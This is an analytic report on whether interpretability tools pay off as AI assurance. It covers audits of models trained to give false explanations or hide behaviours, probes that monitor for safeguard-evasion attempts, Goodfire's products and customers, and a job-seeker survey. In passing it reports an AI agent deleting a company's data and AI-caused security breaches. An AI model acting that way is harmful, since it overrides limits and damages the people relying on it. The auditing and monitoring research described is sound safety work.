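Interpretability tools were somewhat more useful when models explained themselves poorly. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules. Some also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. When the models were truthful, asking them to explain their decisions worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the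 decision raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help:

*gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)*

where *I* is the information the tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what its past decisions and explanations already reveal. If *I* is zero, the tool is worthless for prediction however detailed its output. A buyer should therefore compare an interpretability tool with a good audit that uses only prompts, not with no audit at all.

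Other comparisons are mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) gave AI auditors models with hidden behaviours to uncover. For models trained in one way, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference for models trained in another way. The best prompt-only tools did better in both cases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models. All three of its interpretability tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one made them worse at finding age bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found substantial bias in some cases where ordinary tests showed little, and confirmed the risk with a different set of prompts.

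These results suggest that an interpretability tool is worth trying when a model's account of its behaviour may be false or ordinary tests have missed something. The behaviours in these comparisons were common enough to measure, so the results don't show that such a tool finds rare, irreversible failures.

### Reading a model as it acts

A probe, a simpler use of interpretability, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether, say, the user is asking for something dangerous. The model has already produced that activity, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that using a second, equally capable model as a monitor could double the cost of a service. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes detected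 attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

A probe needs a low running cost when failures are rare. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is mistaken, and a probe catches 90% of mistakes but also flags 0.1% of correct payments. Per 100,000 payments, it raises about 101 alarms, of which an average of 0.9 are real. At $3 per review, the alarms cost $303, so the probe covers that cost only if catching a mistake saves more than about $340. It does so for $2,000 payments that nobody can recover, but not for $2,000 payments that are 95% recoverable. For the irrecoverable payments, the probe saves about $1,500 per 100,000 payments after review costs, so it is worth using only if running it costs less than 1.5 cents per payment.

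This calculation also assumes that reviewers notice one real mistake among more than 100 false alarms. The probe may perform worse in use than in tests. Google's researchers found that probes can fail when inputs differ from those used in training, especially when the inputs are much longer. This is a serious weakness when monitoring AI agents, because their records can be very long.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a high test score doesn't make a probe a good alarm. It cites a detector that scored 0.998 out of 1 at separating malicious cases from harmless ones but may have been responding to something other than the malicious content. It also cites a study in which a model scored 0.94 at predicting agents' failures, yet intervening when it predicted failure could make the agents less successful.

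Rare failures also provide few examples for training a probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results when researchers have many examples of normal behaviour and only a few of the behaviour they want to detect. One of its two tasks was detecting spam, which is much easier to recognise than a new kind of misbehaviour.

Proving that a probe works takes more examples than training it. By the 3 ÷ *n* bound, a vendor needs about 300 examples of one kind of failure to show that its probe misses less than 1% of such failures, and the probe has to catch all the examples. A vendor can't supply those examples for a failure that nobody has seen.

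### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is the best-known company specialising in interpretability. Its first product, Ember, let customers inspect and adjust the internal features of certain open models. Contrary Research, run by an investment firm, lists Ember's prices as $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens, depending on model size. As with evaluation software, the charges depend on how much customers use the product, not on how much damage a mistake would do.

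Goodfire's newer product, Silico, is a platform with an AI agent that runs experiments on a customer's model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the price for companies at $1,000 per user per month, and says projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers "can easily reach 7 figures". A $1 million project would bring in about the same revenue as 83 Silico users paying for a year. Goodfire does not appear to have published its revenue, so we can't tell how many subscriptions or projects it has sold.

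SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the February round valued the company at $1.25 billion. The $150 million was in addition to $59 million from investors including Anthropic. These sums are weak evidence of demand for assurance, for the same reasons that evaluation companies' valuations are, and because Goodfire also sells several other things.

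The table sorts its named partners by what they seem to want. The last column is an inference.

| Partner | Reported work | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute | Finding biological features inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA | Scientific discovery |
| Radical AI | Research on new materials | Scientific discovery |
| Rakuten | Detecting personal data before further processing | Cheaper monitoring and some assurance |
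| Haize Labs | Finding a model's weaknesses | Evaluation |
| OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training | Better models and some assurance |

Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports a similar mix of discovery and model improvement, with about 30% more viable candidate materials from one model and 58% fewer hallucinations from another. A better model is less likely to make an irreversible mistake, but customers would pay for one even if they could easily retry after every error.

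Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, comes closest to buying a check that runs before an irreversible action. Its agents handle customers' messages, and once personal data reaches an outside system, Rakuten may be unable to get it back. Goodfire built probes that detect this data so that Rakuten can filter it out first. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* found that these probes, trained on artificial data, worked much better on real data than other probes. Goodfire reports that they also performed about as well as a language model used as a judge and cost 15 to 500 times less.

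That selling point limits what the purchase can show about irreversibility. As with human review of payments, the cost of the alternative caps the price. If a language-model judge would catch the same leaks, Rakuten would pay no more for the probes than for the judge, however damaging a leak might be. The possible damage would affect the price only if the judge were too slow or expensive to check every message, because Rakuten would then have to leave some messages unchecked without the probes.

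OpenAI's interest is more clearly linked to serious incidents. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. Goodfire turned down the acquisition, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nobody can undo a break-in at another company, but understanding how the AI caused it could help OpenAI prevent others.

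In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire's task is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The breaches may well have made OpenAI more willing to pay for interpretability, but the same work would also help it train better models. No price for the assurance part is public.

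Goodfire may have a better case for assurance with its work on predicting what a model will learn. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods, describes how Goodfire used them to predict changes in a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Developers can use these predictions before the model acts, but many would want them just to avoid wasting money on a bad training run.

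### Who can buy interpretability

Most interpretability tools need access to a model's internal activity, which a company normally doesn't get when it uses a closed model through an API. PocketOS, whose data Claude deleted, could not have bought a probe from Goodfire and run it on Claude. It would have needed Anthropic to provide one, or an agent that ran on an open model. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers Silico to companies that train or fine-tune models. The companies that can use such tools may therefore not be the ones that lose the most from an irreversible mistake.

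The largest developers also do much of this work themselves. Google and Anthropic, for example, both research probes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems. That shift favours cheap monitors over the fuller understanding that would help most with rare failures.

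Goodfire's competitors are small, and as of 2025 few of them focused on assurance. Contrary Research describes Reticular, which interprets models of proteins, and Tilde, which had raised $8 million and was moving towards infrastructure for training interpretability models. Wisent came closer to assurance, selling guardrails that read a model's internal activity and change its behaviour, but it had raised at most £500,000. If companies were eager to pay for interpretability as protection against irreversible mistakes, more sellers would probably offer it.

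### Explanations and appeals in hiring

People affected by an AI's decisions may also value an explanation. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human alternative from the start or an independent audit for bias. The table shows each feature's average effect on the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

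| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
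| An independent body audits for bias | +6.8 |

An appeal makes a wrongful rejection at least partly reversible, and it was somewhat more attractive than an explanation, which does not by itself change the decision. The bias audit, the closest item on the list to an assurance tool, had the smallest effect.

Offering an appeal or an explanation had about the same effect on job seekers' preferences when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%. If job seekers valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have been about three times as valuable at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value such features as a sign of respect, or may doubt that an appeal to an error-prone employer would work. Either way, the value formula does not describe these preferences well.

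The experiment varied explanations and appeals independently, and its data are public, so someone could check whether an explanation mattered more when applicants had no appeal. That would be a fairly direct test of whether irreversibility makes people want to understand a decision.

These were hypothetical choices by people subject to the system, not purchases by the firms that would run it. Nobody had to give up pay or a job opportunity to get the features. An employer would pay for explanations only if they attracted applicants, satisfied a regulator or reduced its legal risk. It might not lose many applicants without them, since some people in the study doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. An employer could also have a recruiter write a "meaningful explanation" instead of using an interpretability tool.

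Wang and colleagues also discuss research on lending, in which people valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision. Rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. That research measured attitudes, not what borrowers or banks would pay. In another study they cite, people valued interpretability at every level of AI accuracy, but rated it as less important when the AI was more accurate. If firms reacted the same way, more accurate models would reduce demand for interpretability, even though the remaining failures would be the rare ones that ordinary tests are most likely to miss.
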